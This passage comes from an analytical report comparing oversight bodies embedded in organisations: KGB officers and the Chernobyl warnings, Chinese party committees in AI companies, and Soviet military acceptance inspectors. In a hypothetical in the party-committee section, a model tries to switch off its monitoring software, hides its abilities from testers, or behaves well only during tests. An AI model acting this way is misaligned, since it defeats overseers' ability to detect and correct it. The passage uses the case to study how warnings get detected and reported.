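The First Department formally answered to the head of the plant, and most of its staff were not KGB officers. But the KGB had a say in choosing the department's head and often recruited informers among its staff. Defense plants also had a deputy director for security, usually a KGB officer working under cover. Another KGB officer oversaw the site from outside and ran informers in it. In 1962 the KGB's chairman put these officers in charge of clearances too. An engineer might therefore have to report a safety concern to someone who could end the engineer's career.

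### The costs of secrecy

Harrison argues in *Secret Leviathan* (2023) that secrecy helped the Bolsheviks build a powerful state but, beyond a certain point, made it less capable. Secrecy slowed ordinary business, encouraged officials to put off decisions and left the elite itself badly informed.

By the mid-1980s the KGB was making up to 2.5 million background checks a year. In 1988 it concluded that its vetting for the lowest level of clearance, about a million checks a year, was useless. An internal audit in the Ulyanovsk region that February found that 26% of people with access to secrets did no secret work. Yuri Andropov, the KGB's chairman, had written in 1977 that needless limits on exchanging information were harming Soviet science and technology. At a parliamentary committee meeting in 1990, speakers put the cost of unjustified secrecy at 30 to 40 billion rubles a year, about as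 much as the state spent on education and health. That figure can only be a guess, since nobody can count the discoveries that secrecy prevented.

In 1983, two ministries drew up lists that classified data on accidents, explosions and fires, including the total number of workers killed. These were the most dangerous secrecy rules because engineers cannot learn from a failure at another plant if they do not know that it happened.

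Most security officers were looking for ideological offences rather than technical faults. In October 1985 the KGB's chief in Vilnius said that 85% of the reports his industrial officers checked concerned "ideological sabotage", such as anti-Soviet remarks, links with the church and underground videotapes. In 1986 the Ukrainian KGB opened 285 preliminary files on anti-Soviet propaganda and ten on espionage. Officers also had to prevent industrial emergencies, but Lezina deliberately leaves that work out. These figures therefore do not show how much effort went into it, and the files on Chernobyl give a better idea.

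### What the KGB reported from Chernobyl

Tykhyy's *From Archives of VUChK-GPU-NKVD-KGB* summarizes 121 documents that Ukraine's security service published in 2001, 20 of them from before the Chernobyl disaster. Tykhyy considers the KGB a unique source because it answered to neither the nuclear industry nor the army and could check one informant against another. However, the security service, as the KGB's successor, chose the documents and had an interest in showing that the KGB had been alert.

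In April 1973, while builders were still laying the foundations of the Chernobyl plant, the KGB's chief in the Kyiv region, Fesenko, told the regional party secretary that the slab under the reactor contained the wrong steel (Fesenko, 1973, *Memo Report from the Head of the KGB Administration*). The design called for reinforcement with a strength of 3,400 kilograms per square centimeter, but the builders had used steel rated at 2,700, about a fifth weaker. Someone had erased and altered the drawings to match. In February 1976 the plant received defective water pipes, and its director, Viktor Bryukhanov, sent them on for assembly instead of returning them. The KGB told the regional party committee, but bad pipes kept arriving from the same factory, according to LB.ua (2026).

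In the best-known warning, *Construction Flaws at the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant*, Andropov (1979) told the party's Central Committee on February 21, 1979, that faulty work on the second unit could lead to accidents. Pillars in the generator hall stood up to 100 millimeters out of line. A deputy head of construction had ordered workers to fill in the foundations over damaged waterproofing, which could let groundwater in and radioactive contamination out. Interruptions in pouring the heaviest concrete had left gaps and layers in it. Over nine months, 170 people had been injured.

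Both the party and the Ministry of Power responded to the KGB's note on construction flaws at Chernobyl, although Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *KGB Report on Construction Flaws at Chernobyl* says that the Central Committee filed it away. A Central Committee file list in the Wilson Center's archive includes a report on the matter from the party's machine-building department, dated March 23. The Ministry of Power, whose reply ibiblio's *Construction Flaws* reproduces, said that a commission had set a strict timetable for repairs and that some were finished. It had also ordered closer quality checks at every nuclear plant under construction.

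Andropov's note therefore passed the first three steps of the warning chain and led to some action at the fifth. The KGB had given the leadership information from outside the ministry responsible for building and running the plant, but the leadership relied on that same ministry to deal with the complaint. The ministry assured the party that the station was operating successfully, which did not settle a complaint about waterproofing that may take years to fail.

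In March 1984 the KGB (1984) reported that concrete around the steam separators of Chernobyl's third unit was breaking up because the walls had reached more than 160°C, when the limit was 90°C. Its sources were an agent, a "trusted individual" and a "resident", who handled other informers. The fourth unit, which exploded two years later, had a similar problem. After the KGB told the plant, specialists confirmed the damage, but the managers only shored up the structure. In October 1984 the KGB reported that it had formally warned the plant about other design faults in August and that the plant had still not taken the necessary measures.

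Some warnings did lead to repairs. In February 1986 the KGB reported that builders of the fifth unit had used gravel too coarse to fill the spaces around the steel in a floor meant to carry 1,000 tons of equipment. The builders had to replace hundreds of square meters of concrete. A fault like that is easy to admit, because anyone can measure gravel and replacing the concrete does not raise doubts about the reactor's design.

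### The accident of 1982

On September 9, 1982, a fuel channel burst in Chernobyl's first reactor. The next day the KGB reported that there was no contamination of the plant. On September 13 it passed on similar assurances from Bryukhanov and his chief engineer, and on September 14 it reported high radiation inside and around the building. For the first few days, the KGB's information was no more reliable than what the managers told it.

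After that, the KGB was more useful. The nuclear industry's commission concluded that the public needed no special protection, but scientists from Ukraine's Academy of Sciences found radioactive particles near a village five kilometers away, with activity hundreds of times the permitted level, and thought they could be lethal. The KGB reported both findings to its Ukrainian headquarters, and a similar top-secret report went to the republic's party leader, who might otherwise have heard only the industry's version. The KGB also reported no panic or rumors, but the authorities had kept the accident secret, so the villagers had little chance to learn of it.

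### A shutdown system that could speed up the reaction

None of these reports described the flaw that probably did most to destroy the fourth reactor. *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), explains the flaw.

Chernobyl's reactors were a type called the RBMK. Operators slowed the chain reaction by lowering rods of neutron-absorbing material into the core from above. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorber to keep water out of the channel when the absorber was up. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water above and below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction there briefly sped up.

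This hardly mattered if plenty of rods were already partway into the core, because lowering those slowed the reaction at once. Engineers expressed this reserve as an equivalent number of standard rods, and the rules required at least 15. Calculations made after the accident show that with a reserve of about 30 rods, the emergency shutdown slowed the reaction strongly. With 15, its effect was weak for the first six seconds, and with seven, it accelerated the reaction for the first eight seconds.

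Physicists saw the effect in November and December 1983, when they tested the new reactors at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl's fourth unit. On February 2, 1984, the institute that had designed the reactor sent a letter about the effect, which the website Forgotten Chernobyl has published in translation. The site credits Ignalina's operators with the letter, but the letterhead is the institute's. The mailing list included the Kurchatov Institute, which was the reactor's scientific supervisor, and the directors of the Kursk, Smolensk, Ignalina and Chernobyl plants, including Chernobyl's Bryukhanov.

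The letter was not alarming. Lowering the 24 emergency rods had added reactivity of at most 3% of β, the threshold above which a chain reaction grows too fast to control, and dropping all the rods together had never added any. The institute called this "a known phenomenon" and proposed keeping no more than 150 of the rods fully raised and the others inserted at least half a meter. It also promised to work on a better rod.

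The Kurchatov Institute was more worried. It noted that when a reactor dropped to half power, an emergency shutdown might speed up the reaction, and that "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations". It wanted new rods, a study of unusual operating conditions and, in the meantime, an operating rule limiting raised rods. None of this happened before the accident.

### Why the operators did not know

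On the night of April 25–26, 1986, operators at the fourth unit ran an electrical test at very low power with almost all the control rods raised. The computer that calculated the reserve, which was counted in control rods, stood about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. The operators probably did not know how low the reserve had fallen. They had learned to treat the 15-rod minimum as a way of keeping power even across the core, and did not know that the emergency shutdown depended on it. The advisory group thinks the shutdown, which came just before the final surge, may well have been decisive, but doubts anyone will ever know for certain.

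The evidence points more to misjudgment than to a First Department keeping the warning secret. A Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, whose 1991 findings INSAG-7 reprints, concluded that the designers had not told operators about the danger because the designers themselves had not understood how bad the consequences could be. INSAG-7 itself describes a widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never arise. People noticed the flaw and reported it to those who could fix it, who did not believe it was urgent. The commission said that even the proposed 150-rod limit would have allowed the reserve to fall to between three and five rods.

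In November 1975 an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. A government commission later understood that the reactor's design was at fault, and the Kurchatov Institute asked for a faster emergency shutdown system, but the real cause was kept secret from the people running the other RBMK plants. Knowing about Leningrad would have given operators a reason to take the 1984 letter seriously, if their director had shown it to them.

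The ministry responsible for the reactor's design also controlled the state committee for nuclear safety until 1984, so the KGB was one of the few outside bodies able to raise the alarm. *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations* (Samoilov, 1983), written by a Moscow officer in May 1983, called the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants the most dangerous in the country. *Report from Colonel M.A. Turko, Director of the 6th Department* (Turko, 1984), written by another Moscow officer in August 1984, asked the local KGB to find the weakest points of Chernobyl's first two reactors. Both men worried about burst pipes and the lack of a protective shell, but neither mentioned the control rods, although Bryukhanov had been sent the letter about them six months before Turko wrote. The officers depended on the specialists they consulted, because an informer could see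 a cracking wall but only a reactor physicist could have explained the letter to the KGB.

### Hidden defects in the West

Western nuclear programs also withheld information about dangers. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, the British government withheld its full inquiry report for thirty years. The American case is closer to Chernobyl. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but it had not done so by March 1979, when much the same mistake led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

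So a free press and independent courts do not ensure that a manufacturer passes on a warning. The two systems differ much more in how they respond after an accident. The IAEA credits the United States with far-reaching changes after Three Mile Island, whereas the Soviet authorities hid the cause of the Leningrad accident from plant managers. Windscale, which made plutonium for bombs, suggests that military secrecy can lead to similar concealment in a democracy.

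Outsiders could not have found the rod flaw before 1986 without detailed data on the reactor. At a conference in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts presented some of that data, blamed the operators and did not mention the flaw. Foreign analysts found it hard to reproduce the power surge from what they had been told, so they looked for another cause, and some publicly suggested the control rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987, four years after their colleagues had measured it.

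## Party committees and state security inside Chinese companies and laboratories

KGB officers in Soviet workplaces did not answer to the managers they watched. In a Chinese company, the party works mainly through a committee of the company's own employees, usually including some managers. Such a committee can see much of what happens at an AI developer, but its members may have strong reasons not to report that the company's best product is dangerous.

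### The boss as party secretary

The party's charter calls for a party organization in any workplace with at least three full party members. The *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) requires companies to let these organizations operate and to give them what they need. At the end of 2025 the party had 1.692 million organizations in companies and 1.017 million in public institutions, a category that includes universities and many research institutes, according to the party's statistical communiqué, which Xinhua released in June 2026.

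The share of private companies with a party organization is harder to establish. MacroPolo, an archive of research on China's economy, puts it at about 73% by 2024, up from less than 30% a decade earlier. That cannot be a share of all registered companies, because China has more than 50 million private ones, and 1.692 million party organizations, at one per company, would cover about 3% of them. The 2024 date is also doubtful, since the party published almost the same percentage for 2017. The uncertainty matters less for the largest technology firms, since Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all have party organizations.

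A state company's party committee usually has five to nine members. Under the party's 2019 regulations for state companies, one person should normally be both party secretary and chairman of the board, and a general manager who belongs to the party should be deputy secretary. The committee discusses major business decisions before the board or the managers make them. These decisions include strategy, restructuring, large investments and important workplace safety matters. The company must write the committee's role into its articles of association.

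Suppose a state telecommunications company wants to build a data center for training AI models. The chairman takes the plan to the party committee, which the chairman also leads. The plan then goes to the board, where several members have already approved it as members of the committee. If the chairman has overlooked a danger, the party committee is unlikely to correct the mistake.

A private company's party committee mainly sees that the company obeys the law, organizes political study and recruits members. It has no general right to discuss business decisions first, though according to MacroPolo some committees do take part in them. The secretary may be a founder, a manager or a full-time party worker, and the national statistics do not show how common each is. According to a Hoover Institution essay, even Alibaba and its partner Ant Group, the best-documented cases, have complex party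 organizations that investors rarely hear about. ByteDance's is even more obscure.

Research institutes follow one of two patterns, both described in the charter text published by China Daily (2007). In some, as in public universities, the head works under the party committee, which decides major questions. In others, the director is in charge and the party organization has a supporting role.

Every committee reports to a higher party committee. For a state company's subsidiary, this is usually the parent company's committee. For a private start-up, it is often the committee of a city district or technology park. The officials there may have worked hard to attract the start-up and will want it to grow.

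### Shareholders and secrecy officers

The state can also buy a small stake that comes with a board seat. Investors call these stakes "golden shares" because they carry far more power than their size suggests. In 2021 the Chinese authorities took a stake and a board seat in ByteDance's Chinese subsidiary. Investors and lawyers told Oster and Osawa of The Information that Tencent, Alibaba and the video company Kuaishou could expect the same, as part of an effort to oversee social media and news. A director appointed for that purpose would probably give banned content priority over dangerous abilities in a model.

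The newer AI developers have quite different owners. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced their shareholdings in August 2026 and found that DeepSeek's founder held 81.6% of its Chinese company. Government bodies accounted for 18.1% of Moonshot, another leading developer. The size of a stake is a poor guide to how much its owner knows about the company. A director with a 1% stake can read the board's papers and may know more than a government fund that owns a large stake but never visits.

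The closest Chinese counterpart to the Soviet First Department is the secrecy office. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, requires organizations that handle state secrets to set up such an office or put someone in charge of secrecy work. This would apply to a private AI developer that took on classified projects. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work and keep secret what they learn about it.

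An intelligence officer who suspected that a model was dangerous could therefore demand an engineer's help. But the duty to assist does not require the engineer to volunteer information, so the officer would have to know what to ask. According to the Hoover Institution's essay, state security and the cyber authorities help the CCDI, the party's main means of controlling companies, pursue corruption and disloyalty.

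### Travel limits on AI staff

In May 2026 news agencies reported that China had restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff at firms including Alibaba and DeepSeek. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) attributes the restrictions to fears that Western companies were poaching talent. By the end of September the restrictions covered start-up founders, lead researchers, managers, and their spouses and children, according to the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026). Even short private trips needed approval from the central authorities in Beijing.

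China also introduced exit rules for the whole population on September 15. BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) describes them as covering anyone officials consider a potential threat to technology security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) describes a narrower rule for people engaged in illegal activities that threaten national or industrial security. The state newspaper's wording, quoted by ChinaTechNews, covers people "suspected" of breaking export or technology trade rules in ways that may threaten security. If suspicion is enough, BNN Bloomberg's broader description is closer to how officials could use the rules.

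Specialists who discussed China's AI controls in DigiChina's *Forum* in July 2026 found it unclear whether Beijing was worried about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals or about leaks of know-how. The reported reasons for the travel limits all concern leaks.

The travel limits still affect safety warnings. A researcher who cannot leave China cannot describe a dangerous model from outside the reach of its police, and now has to consider a family that cannot leave either. Foreign colleagues lose the chance to ask awkward questions informally at conferences abroad. The KGB's travel checks isolated Soviet scientists in much the same way.

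The restrictions could help with oversight in one way. Beijing must know who the important people at each developer are to enforce them, so it has a list of experts it could question separately and in private. The news reports do not mention Beijing using the list this way.

### The World Internet Conference visits

The World Internet Conference is a Beijing-based international organization whose founders include Chinese state bodies, Alibaba and Tencent. In June 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Mobilizes Tech Champions to Standardize State-Managed Artificial Intelligence Governance* reported that the conference's AI committee had visited Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and the cybersecurity firms 360, QiAnXin and DBAPPSecurity. The article calls the visits a "sweeping inspection" and says the companies had controls at every stage from training a model to releasing it. They filtered what their models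 could say and tested them internally, including through "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

The article is openly hostile to Chinese regulation, and "inspection" is probably the wrong word for the visits. World Internet Conference (2026), the conference's own account of a meeting in March, describes research for a report on the risks of the most advanced AI. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and 360 took part. The visits seem more consistent with this research than with a crackdown.

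The visitors also had close ties to the companies they visited. The committee's chief chair is Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba Cloud, according to China Daily (2025). Its vice chairs include a vice president of QiAnXin and the chief scientist of 360. The World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) lists Alibaba and DBAPPSecurity among the safety program's members. Unlike most party secretaries and discipline inspectors, such visitors can understand what engineers show them. But Alibaba would have little to fear from a committee chaired by the founder of its cloud business, and ChinaTechNews mentions no company that fell short.

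Some outsiders take part in the project. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, co-leads the safety program, and experts from several international organizations discussed the draft outline in March. The conference planned to publish the findings at its 2026 summit in Wuzhen. A published report that named a weakness at one of the six companies would be better evidence of real scrutiny than the visits.

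### What a committee could notice

In a hypothetical case, a tester at a private AI company finds, three weeks before launch, that a new model sometimes tries to switch off the software monitoring it. She belongs to the company's party branch, but the branch secretary is also the vice president in charge of the launch, so her party membership doesn't give her a second person to tell. The party committee above the branch is in a district that has subsidized the company's computing.

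Lack of skill need not be the main obstacle. The party admitted 281,000 professional and technical staff in 2025 alone, so a developer's committee could easily include good engineers. Even members without technical training could notice that the company had skipped a test or that several safety staff had resigned in the same month, but they would struggle to judge whether a model had learned to behave well only during tests. The KGB had a similar difficulty at Chernobyl, where its informers could see cracked concrete but did not warn it about the control rods.

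Members' interests are a bigger problem. Nye and Sun (2026), in *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment*, argue that AI companies now adopt the state's priorities before anyone orders them to. These companies had watched regulators fine the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan and Alibaba 18.2 billion, and they also need the state's help. In March 2025 the city of Shenzhen gave more than 40 AI and robotics firms nearly 200 million yuan in vouchers for computing power. Shanghai later offered vouchers worth 6 billion yuan, enough to cover some companies' entire bill for renting computing power.

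After the United States put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025, the company rebuilt its work around Chinese hardware and trained its GLM-5 model on 100,000 Huawei chips. This made the model evidence that China could manage without American technology. A party secretary who reported that GLM-5 was unsafe would be criticizing a national achievement as well as a product. Zhipu has not been unusually careless, however. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates the company, under its international name Z.ai, as more transparent than its Chinese peers and credits it with some useful preparation for incidents.

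Nye and Sun also describe *biaotai*, the public declarations of loyalty that executives make to keep their access to computing power and permits. The declarations work much like the cheering in Gehlbach and Luo's model. If every company has to declare that it shares the state's priorities, including safety, Beijing cannot use the declarations to identify a company that does not share them.

The rules give little help to a committee member who is worried about a dangerous AI model. The charter requires party organizations to make sure that managers obey the law and do not harm the interests of the state or the public. A determined secretary could read that as covering such a model, but the text goes on to name financial and personnel rules and sets no procedure for technical risks. The 2019 regulations make workplace safety a matter for a state company's party committee, but the term normally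 refers to fires, explosions and injuries. National AI rules may require the company to report some incidents, but that does not require its party committee to look for them.

Voluntary promises do not fill the gap. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu and DeepSeek were among the first to sign the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, which include sharing research findings with the public. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted in 2025 that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. It also found that no Chinese company had fulfilled the separate pledges that developers from several countries made in Seoul, although compliance was uneven elsewhere too.

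Committees will probably pay most attention to the risks that their superiors ask about. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese developers treated safety largely as a matter of compliance, while regulators focused on information security and content. A party secretary would hear within the hour about a model that insulted Xi, but might not hear about one that hid its abilities from testers.

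### The insider's advantage

One can reasonably prefer the embedded committee to an outside auditor, because its members are there all year, hear complaints in the canteen and know which deadlines have slipped. An auditor sees what the company has agreed to show. The evaluations run by CAICT, a state research institute, have this weakness. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), companies register their models for testing in June and July and can then receive a certificate. A company could choose not to register a worrying model.

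The advantage can be large when a fault is rare. Suppose the model in the example tries to switch off its monitor in one test run out of 200. The chance of seeing this at least once in *n* runs is

1 − 0.995^*n*.

An auditor with time for 100 runs has about a 39% chance of seeing it, while the company's own staff, who might do 1,000, have a 99% chance.

But that is the chance that the staff find the fault, and the committee learns of it only if somebody tells it. If the auditor always reports what the tests find, the committee is the better source only if at least 40% of the faults the staff find are both reported to the committee and passed on by it. In Ryazan, a district party secretary responded to a true warning about missing meat by having its author denounced. A secretary whose career depends on a model's success might also pass on well under 40% of warnings.

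A leader could raise that percentage by appointing a secretary from outside the company with no stake in its products, and by giving testers the right to report directly to Beijing. The leader could also give the auditor access to the staff's full test records, which would remove much of the insider's advantage. The best evidence that the present arrangement works would be a documented case of a party committee delaying a model's release because it failed a safety test.

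## Military representatives as quality inspectors in defense plants

Soviet military representatives worked inside defense plants, but for the military, whose soldiers would have to fight with the weapons they accepted. This gave them a good reason to reject bad weapons, whereas the party secretary inside an AI company often gains when its product succeeds. The representatives rejected a great many weapons, but they also helped plants hide late deliveries from Stalin.

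### An officer inside the plant

The defense ministry created the post of military representative in February 1930. Four years earlier the army had planned to send 16 to 18 officers into defense plants as "military assistants", but they could only advise the manager, not refuse a delivery, according to *Voenpriemka* ("military acceptance") by Harrison and Simonov (2000). By 1940 the armed forces had 20,281 representatives and support staff. An estimate for 1938 is only two or three thousand, so the figures may not cover the same kinds of staff.

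Rules from 1939 let representatives enter any part of the plant at any hour and read any document about production. They could refuse substandard goods and, if necessary, stop the production line, though not simply to put pressure on the managers. Managers could appeal to higher authority but had no right to interfere.

Every Soviet factory also had its own quality department, which in practice answered to the director. *Quality, Experience, and Monopoly* (Markevich and Harrison 2006) describes a quality chief at an arms factory who refused to approve defective goods without a written order. The director backed down, then fired the quality chief two months later. Another director stopped a quality chief's telegram to the ministry on the grounds that only the director could write to the ministry.

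The defense ministry protected its representatives from this kind of pressure by paying them well itself. At one factory in 1947, the quality department's staff averaged 400 rubles a month including bonuses, while the representatives' civilian employees earned 600 and the officers up to 2,000. One jealous quality chief said that the military team needed 40 minutes to make its decisions and could spend the rest of the day catching flies and singing songs. The army thought it normal for representatives to spend no more than half their time on acceptance work.

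Military representatives depended on the plants they inspected for apartments, offices and consumer goods, which left them open to influence. In 1933 the secret police reported that plants had also set up bonus funds for them, with payments usually tied to the quantity of goods they accepted. The government banned such payments in 1934. In April 1938 the defense minister, Kliment Voroshilov, banned rewards of apartments, furniture and cars as well, and told factory managers to stop asking him to reward his own representatives. Another ban followed in 1939, which suggests that the earlier ones had not worked.

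Yet Markevich and Harrison found only one specific case of attempted bribery in the archives. In 1936 the director of a munitions factory with an urgent order for Spain offered a representative cash to accept substandard goods. The representative reported it, and the director lost his job and his party membership. Many relevant files are still secret, so bribery may have been more common. But representatives who were well paid and had plenty of free time had a lot to lose by taking bribes.

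### Eight attempts per carbine

In January and February 1934 the Tula gun factory made 3,000 carbines and presented them for acceptance 23,000 times, almost eight times each on average. It also made 106 machine guns, and the military representatives accepted none. At a munitions plant in 1940, the factory's quality department scrapped 2.7% of 6.6 million shell cases, and the military representative scrapped another 10.5%. The representative at an aircraft factory that year found up to 80 defects in planes that the quality department had passed.

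Managers fought back by complaining. In April 1938, at the height of the Great Terror, a workshop chief at an aircraft factory wrote to the head of the secret police, accusing a representative named Mikhailov of sabotage for scrapping good parts. The industry's minister held an inquiry, which upheld the charge and added that Mikhailov had links with arrested "enemies of the people". His fate is unknown. Complaints could also backfire. In 1946, a factory director complained that representatives were making him destroy good products, but a long review concluded that every rejected item was substandard.

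Most disputes ended in bargaining. A minister might ask the army to take 200 unfinished aircraft, or a batch of guns with an uncertified oil. Representatives could offer help with supplies in return for better work. They also could not reject everything, because the army needed weapons, and during the war they accepted many that they knew were faulty. Markevich and Harrison give these figures for one large tank factory:

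| Year | Accepted tanks with no defects | Average defects per accepted tank |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 7% | 3.6 |
| 1943 | 14% | 2.4 |
| 1944 | 29% | 1.7 |
| 1945 | 49% | 0.8 |

The factory had just been assembled from plants evacuated from five cities, which helps explain its terrible start. Across the tank industry, representatives accepted 99% of the tanks supplied in July 1943, often after repeated tests. Accepting flawed tanks was reasonable if a tank with a leaking seal was better than no tank. But it also did harm, since technical faults accounted for 12% of Soviet tank losses during the war.

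Accepting equipment also gave representatives a reason to defend it, because accurate reports of its defects would implicate them. At one aircraft factory in 1939, representatives accepted unfinished planes on the plant's written guarantees, as well as bombers whose engines became too cold in level flight. The head of air force purchasing called party members who objected "cry-babies" and threatened to dismiss them. When military units began to report accidents, the representative called the reports "unverified rumors".

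Plants were better at hiding costs than defects, because military representatives could test a shell without the plant's cooperation but needed its accounts to work out what the shell had cost. Plants often refused to show them these accounts, citing official secrecy. In 1935 the Party Control Commission found that one plant was charging the army 123,900 rubles a ton for a chemical that cost no more than 70,000 to make.

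### A bargain hidden from Stalin

Harrison and Markevich (2008), in *Contracting for Quality under a Dictator*, ask why military representatives who were strict about quality helped defense plants lie about quantity. Plants often met the plan by counting output from the next month, as the Chelyabinsk tank factory did in 1943. The representatives must have known, because they accepted the weapons, but they had reported only two of the cases that the Party Control Commission uncovered.

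Harrison and Markevich argue that the army was vulnerable once it had signed a contract, because finding a plant willing to make a new weapon was slow and difficult. A contracted plant could therefore deliver poor work without much fear of losing the order.

Suppose the army orders 200 tanks at 1 million rubles each, which is what a good tank costs to make. The plant can make a poor one for 750,000 rubles, and a poor tank is worth 60% as much as a good one in battle. The army can see that a tank is poor but cannot prove it to a court. If the army cancels the order, it can spend its 200 million rubles on about 267 poor tanks from another plant, which are worth 160 good ones. The first plant can therefore deliver 100 good tanks and 100 poor ones, also worth 160 good ones, and keep the order while saving 25 million rubles.

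Both sides would prefer a different deal. If the plant delivers 170 good tanks and no poor ones, it saves 30 million rubles and the army gets the equivalent of ten extra good tanks. Any number of good tanks between 160 and 175 is better for both. But the contract is for 200 tanks, and Stalin can count tanks much more easily than he can judge them. The plant will agree only if the army helps to hide the shortfall.

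The archives contain agreements between factory directors and military representatives to report false results. In 1944 the director of an arms factory and its military representative signed a telegram reporting that the factory had completed 101.5% of its April plan. Both knew that the total included weapons delivered in May, and senior officials on both sides had approved the lie by April 30. The army's official said that he had done the same in other cases "to avoid a breakdown of the plan".

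The missing weapons usually arrived within weeks, so the army mostly accepted late deliveries rather than fewer tanks. The bargain may also have been less deliberate than it appears in the model. A representative who needed the plant's goodwill might have signed a false report without getting anything specific in return. But the collusion itself is well documented, and it reached the army's senior supply officials.

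To Stalin, a telegram signed by both the plant and its military customer would have looked like independent confirmation, as would the letter with sixty signatures that defended the false meat figures in Ryazan. A customer's inspector is a good source on what the customer cares about, which here was whether the gun worked, but the customer had a reason to join in the deception about delivery dates.

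### State acceptance in 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev tried the same method to improve the quality of civilian goods. In January 1987 his government put independent inspectors into about 1,500 civilian enterprises under a program called state acceptance, or *gospriemka*. The enterprises were only 3% of industrial facilities, but they included many of the largest and produced a fifth of industrial output, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Quality Control Campaign* (1987).

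At first the inspectors were strict. The backlog of rejected goods awaiting repair averaged 10 to 20% of total production for January and February. The share that failed first inspection was probably higher, since plants would already have fixed some of the rejects. Industrial output fell in both months compared with a year earlier, although bad weather was partly to blame.

Workers lost bonuses when inspectors rejected their output. Gorbachev said in Prague in April that pay had fallen by 20 to 30% at some plants and that the workers "are not complaining". The Soviet press had already reported complaints. One brigade leader wrote to a minister that average earnings had dropped by 30% and that twenty people had retired in two months. At an instruments plant in Kazakhstan, employees refused to work after every truck scale they had made failed inspection. The CIA counted at least five work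 stoppages.

Managers soon found ways around the inspectors:

- One enterprise delayed its quality checks until after dark, when defects were harder to see.
- Plants in Latvia sent rejected bicycles and mopeds straight to the shops instead of repairing them.
- At least four factories called workers back after the inspectors had gone home, and shipped what they made that night.
- A plant sent the same defective scales back to an inspector four times in one day, until the inspector gave in.

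The government also granted exemptions. One Moscow-area instruments plant obtained more than 40 "temporary" changes to its technical documents, which allowed it to keep making substandard goods. A Moscow woman who had saved for three years bought a television bearing the stamp of State Inspection No. 95. Its legs were different lengths, and the screen went blank after an hour and a half.

Official figures showed 20% fewer rejections in the second quarter than in the first. Some plants had improved, for example by building their own measuring instruments or buying better machinery. But the CIA thought the recovery in output came from looser inspection rather than better products. Moscow nevertheless planned to add 727 enterprises to the program in January 1988. Harrison and Simonov, writing later, call the program ineffective.

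The program is a useful but imperfect natural experiment. The government copied the military representatives' independence and power to reject goods, but it did not give civilian plants the first claim on good materials and skilled workers that defense plants had. That priority gave a defense plant manager whose goods failed inspection some chance of making better ones. Many civilian plants had old machines and bad parts from suppliers outside the program. Harrison and Simonov think the lack of priority was decisive, because an economy cannot give every factory priority over the others.

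The civilian inspectors also did not work for the people who would use the goods. An officer who accepted a bad tank might hear about it from a tank crew's commander, but an inspector who accepted a bad television had much less to fear from the buyer. The 1987 experiment cannot separate the effect of this difference from that of the supply problem, because both were present at once. The supply problem probably explains why so many goods failed at first, and the lack of a powerful customer helps to explain why the inspectors gave way so quickly.

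### China's missile scandals

China adopted the Soviet system of military representatives in the 1950s and still stations them in defense plants. They work for the armed forces' equipment departments, so the system depends on those departments wanting honest reports.

In July 2023 the Equipment Development Department, which oversees weapons purchases for China's whole military, publicly asked for tips about corruption in procurement since October 2017. Li Shangfu had run the department for most of that period and had since become defense minister. Days after the request, Xi Jinping replaced the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force, which controls the country's land-based nuclear missiles, with officers from the navy and the air force. Li lost his post that October. When the party expelled him in June 2024, it accused him of taking and paying bribes and of corrupting the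 military equipment sector.

If American reports are right, the fraud also left missiles and silos defective. In January 2024 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with US intelligence assessments, reported that some missiles contained water instead of fuel and that lids on silos in western China did not work properly. The claim about water is hard to believe for China's newer missiles, which use solid fuel, though it could apply to older liquid-fueled ones. The claim about silos is somewhat stronger, because the Pentagon's annual report on China's military said in December 2024 that the investigation had probably led the Rocket Force to repair them. But both accounts rely on American intelligence, so they are not independent.

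The request for tips suggests that corruption may have gone on for nearly six years before the public inquiry, although investigators may simply have chosen 2017 as a starting point. The official announcements did not explain how the inquiry began. The department would have had less need to ask the public if it had reliable reports from its own representatives, but it may have wanted more evidence against people it already suspected.

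A military representative can stop a plant from cheating the army, but has little power over a general who takes the plant's money. A representative who rejects a missile sends the problem up a chain of command that may end with that general. Soviet representatives faced a mild version of this problem when their superiors told them to approve late deliveries. In China, the alleged corruption reached the head of the purchasing department.

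Expulsions and investigations continued after the leadership was replaced. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Another was Wang Houbin, the naval officer whom Xi had put in charge of the Rocket Force in 2023. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the commission's senior vice chairman, who had run the equipment department before Li.

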